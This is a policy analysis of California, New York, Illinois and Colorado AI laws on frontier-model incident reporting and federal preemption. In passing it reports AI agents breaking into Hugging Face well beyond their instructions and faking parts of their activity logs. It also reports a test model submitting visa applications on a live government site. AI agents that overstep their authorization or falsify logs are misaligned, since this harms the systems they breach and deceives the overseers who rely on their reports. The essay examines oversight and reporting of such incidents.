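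In July 2025 Wiener rewrote the next bill, SB 53, to require published safety protocols and incident reports within 15 days, citing the experts' recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). But no state had yet tried such a law, so the experts had to rely on evidence from other industries and from AI research.

Lawmakers then bargained away much of the disclosure the bill would have required. A September 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and stopped requiring developers to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. They also limited certain categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". The analysis cites no evidence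 that reports of harmless incidents would be useless or too costly. The gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed ten months later therefore resulted largely from a political concession.

New York's legislature had passed a broader bill in June 2025. The bill defined incidents much as SB 1047 did and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, had predicted this outcome. It expected Newsom's signature to give Hochul political cover and thought aligning the two laws would help rebut the charge that states were creating a "patchwork" that Congress should preempt.

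When Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, New York was copying a California law that had been in force for less than three months and had no public results to show whether it worked. Illinois used the same incident definition in a law signed on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

| Version | Could a harmless incident be reportable? | Normal deadline | Main influence on the change |
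|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Yes, including some unrequested autonomous behavior | 72 hours | Forecasts of future risk |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Yes, in more categories than in the final law | 15 days | Expert report |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Only dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days | Bargaining with opponents |
| New York bill, June 2025 | Yes, much as in SB 1047 | 72 hours | SB 1047 |
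| New York law, March 2026 | Only dangerous deception of the developer | 72 hours | Alignment with California |
| Illinois law, July 2026 | Only dangerous deception of the developer | 72 hours | The California and New York laws, plus audits |

Illinois required the outside audits that California had dropped, but otherwise the sequence fits the skeptics' theories fairly well. Rose-Ackerman would predict Hochul's wait for California. National groups were also active on both sides in California, which supports Tyler and Gerken. Encode, an advocacy group with a Washington office, cosponsored SB 53, while trade associations such as TechNet sought changes. However, two California organizations also cosponsored the bill, and the governors' decisions mattered a great deal.

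Callander and Harstad's basic model predicts that states will diverge, but their account of eventual harmonization fits the AI laws better, because those laws did not diverge. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A state that hopes to shape the federal rule has reason to write a law that other states can adopt.

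### Colorado's act never got its test

Colorado's 2024 AI Act took a different approach, covering systems used in important decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. Companies would have had to assess those systems for discrimination and take reasonable care to prevent it. A company using such a system would also have had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had discriminated. That notice would have been a kind of incident report for a much more common harm than the catastrophes SB 53 covers.

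Fu and Phillips-Robins report that the idea came from a working group of legislators in several states, but other states held back. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas heavily narrowed its version. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act with reservations, and lawmakers later postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, they replaced it with a narrower law that centers on notifying people affected by automated decisions and letting them challenge the outcome. That law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

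Other states may have learned from Colorado that a broad law is hard to defend politically. But because the law's original duties never applied, states could not learn whether companies would find and report discrimination, or what compliance would cost. The companies that warned of high costs and the advocates who expected large benefits have no better evidence now than they had in 2024.

### What California has measured

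SB 53's supporters, including the Reason Foundation in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, defend it partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. So far its incident reports have missed the most important events. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His conclusion is open to question, because outside investigators at METR, an AI research nonprofit, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. But Snow's office receives the reports, so its interpretation matters in practice. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 (Mission Local).

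Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, since the agents acted well beyond their instructions, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If he is right, California gave up the more informative version of its experiment in 2024.

The evidence for changing the law came from other sources. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own disclosures and the companies their agents had breached. It also reports that OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the Hugging Face break-in. Comparing California with Europe may therefore be more useful than comparing the three states with one another, although GovAI notes that the European system does not require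 an independent investigation either.

A better way to test SB 53 would be to count the serious incidents that became public by other routes and check what share of them companies had reported to the state. If outsiders uncovered 40 incidents in a year and companies had reported only two of them, lawmakers would know that the reporting trigger was too narrow or that companies were ignoring it. People outside the government will struggle to make this comparison because the state's annual summary will be anonymized.

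### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Even so, California has responded to the gap quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, became the first major AI lab to ask the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to reach models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. The proposal would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in but not an agent that took over part of its own developer's network, though the second kind of incident may be the better early warning.

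Newsom went further on September 18, when he gave state agencies two months to recommend changes to California's AI laws (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). He asked them to consider a new definition of critical safety incident that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order also covered auditors based inside AI labs, independent checks on companies' safety documents, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

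California published its recommendations on November 18, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Four outside experts advised on the recommendations, which call for expanded incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom asked Congress to adopt the framework or use it as a floor, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

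None of this has changed what developers must report. The legislature still has to amend SB 53, and a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to speed it up (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The order asked what should trigger a report but not who should be able to read it, so a broader definition could inform the state without telling the public much more.

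This is the clearest case of learning in the history of state AI laws. The state passed a rule, an event showed where it fell short, and officials proposed a specific correction. But the earlier bill had already anticipated the problem, and opponents will have another chance to get the correction removed in negotiations.

### Three laws or one experiment

The three frontier laws use the same definition of an incident, so they test only one approach to what developers must report. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that independent governments produce independent ideas and cover ground that a single regulator would miss. That is a good reason to let states legislate, although these three laws do not show that independence in how they define an incident.

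The laws also vary in other ways, but researchers may learn less from those differences than one might expect. A developer covered by all three laws will probably prepare one report in time for the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. California would then receive its copy early, and researchers couldn't tell how companies would have behaved under its 15-day rule alone. Researchers could compare states with and without breach laws because many companies and victims were in only one group. That kind of comparison is harder for frontier models, which are usually the same in every state.

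If Illinois's audits make a developer safer, people in California also benefit, so comparing harm in the two states would not reveal that effect either. Regulators could still learn from the audits by comparing what the auditors found with what the developer had already disclosed.

Having the same companies in every state could help states compare incident definitions. Suppose California required a report whenever a model escaped its test environment, New York required one only if the model reached another company's systems, and Illinois kept the current rule. Each state would apply a different definition to the same events. After a year, officials could see which reports had alerted them to a real danger and which had only added paperwork.

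That arrangement would burden developers more than the present one, and it would look like the patchwork that supporters of preemption complain about. States could weaken the case for preemption by aligning their laws, which would reduce the cost of compliance, but doing so would also weaken the argument that Congress should leave them free to experiment.

### Whether state laws force Congress to act

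State laws might be valuable even if nobody learns much from them. Roderick Hills, a law professor, argued in *Against Preemption* (2007) that state laws push national questions onto Congress's agenda. Members of Congress often prefer to avoid divisive subjects, and groups seeking more regulation may struggle to get their attention. Businesses facing new state rules have the motive and the resources to ask for a federal law. Hills therefore wanted courts to be reluctant to find preemption, so that industry would have to argue for it openly in Congress.

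Car emissions rules followed this pattern in the 1960s. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that the industry at first treated California's limits as a special case, and called for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits.

The AI debate has partly followed this pattern too. In 2025, supporters of preemption offered no federal reporting duty in return and lost heavily in the Senate. By June 2026, after California and New York had legislated, the main House proposal included a federal reporting duty. By November 2026, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that had opposed SB 53, was asking the incoming Congress for AI safety standards (Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

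AI incidents, as well as state laws, have created pressure for disclosure. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force then said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that it assigned a Defense Department official to design a process for doing so. The task force was responding to the incidents, and Congress was not involved.

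### Vermont's food labels

Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food shows that Hills's mechanism can work well and still leave little disclosure in place. Connecticut and Maine had passed labeling laws that would take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. As Vermont's deadline approached, General Mills and several other food companies announced that they would label products nationwide because separate packaging for one small state was impractical.

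The law took effect on July 1, 2016. On July 29, President Barack Obama signed a federal replacement that immediately barred state labeling rules. The federal law let companies disclose with words, a symbol or a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone, and it set no fines for failing to disclose. Federal labels did not become mandatory until January 2022, so for more than five years neither the states nor the federal government required labels.

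Hills's prediction held, because one state's law led Congress to decide quickly on a subject it had avoided for years. But Hills's theory concerns only whether Congress decides, and the companies that bring an issue to Congress usually want a weaker rule than the state's. There was also a reasonable case for weakening this state's law. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a broad expert consensus that genetically modified foods posed no additional risk, and many people thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers. That objection is weaker for AI incident reports, which officials use to learn about something that has already gone wrong.

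*Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes toward Genetically Engineered Food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after Vermont's labels appeared. Opposition to genetically modified food fell by 19 percent in Vermont relative to elsewhere. The labels were tested in one small state over a short period, and the surveys measured attitudes, not purchases. Still, the study is evidence against the fear that labels would frighten people. It was published two years after Congress overrode Vermont's labeling law.

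### What a temporary ban would do to learning

A three-year ban like the one in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would interrupt states' learning for more than three years. If it had taken effect on January 1, 2027, California would have had to stop enforcing its reporting rule after one year, and the New York and Illinois rules, due to start that day, would never have operated. The ban would end on January 1, 2030, and a state that passed a new law that year would ordinarily begin collecting reports in 2031, with little earlier data for comparison and perhaps few of the staff who had handled the first reports.

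The federal reporting duty in that draft would have made up for some of this, because federal officials could have compared reports of harmless escapes nationwide. But no state could have tested a broader definition on models in development.

Congress could instead freeze state law, leaving existing duties in force while barring new ones. California would keep receiving reports, but it could not adopt the broader definition its review has just proposed. Other states might be less willing to prepare bills without knowing what would follow the freeze, although a known end date could give them time to study the federal results.

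The timing of a ban matters as much as its length. In Callander and Harstad's model, the central government sets a common policy after the states have experimented, so that it can choose among tested policies. A ban in early 2027 would come before New York or Illinois had received any reports. States could still watch Europe, but they could not act on what they learned until the ban ended.
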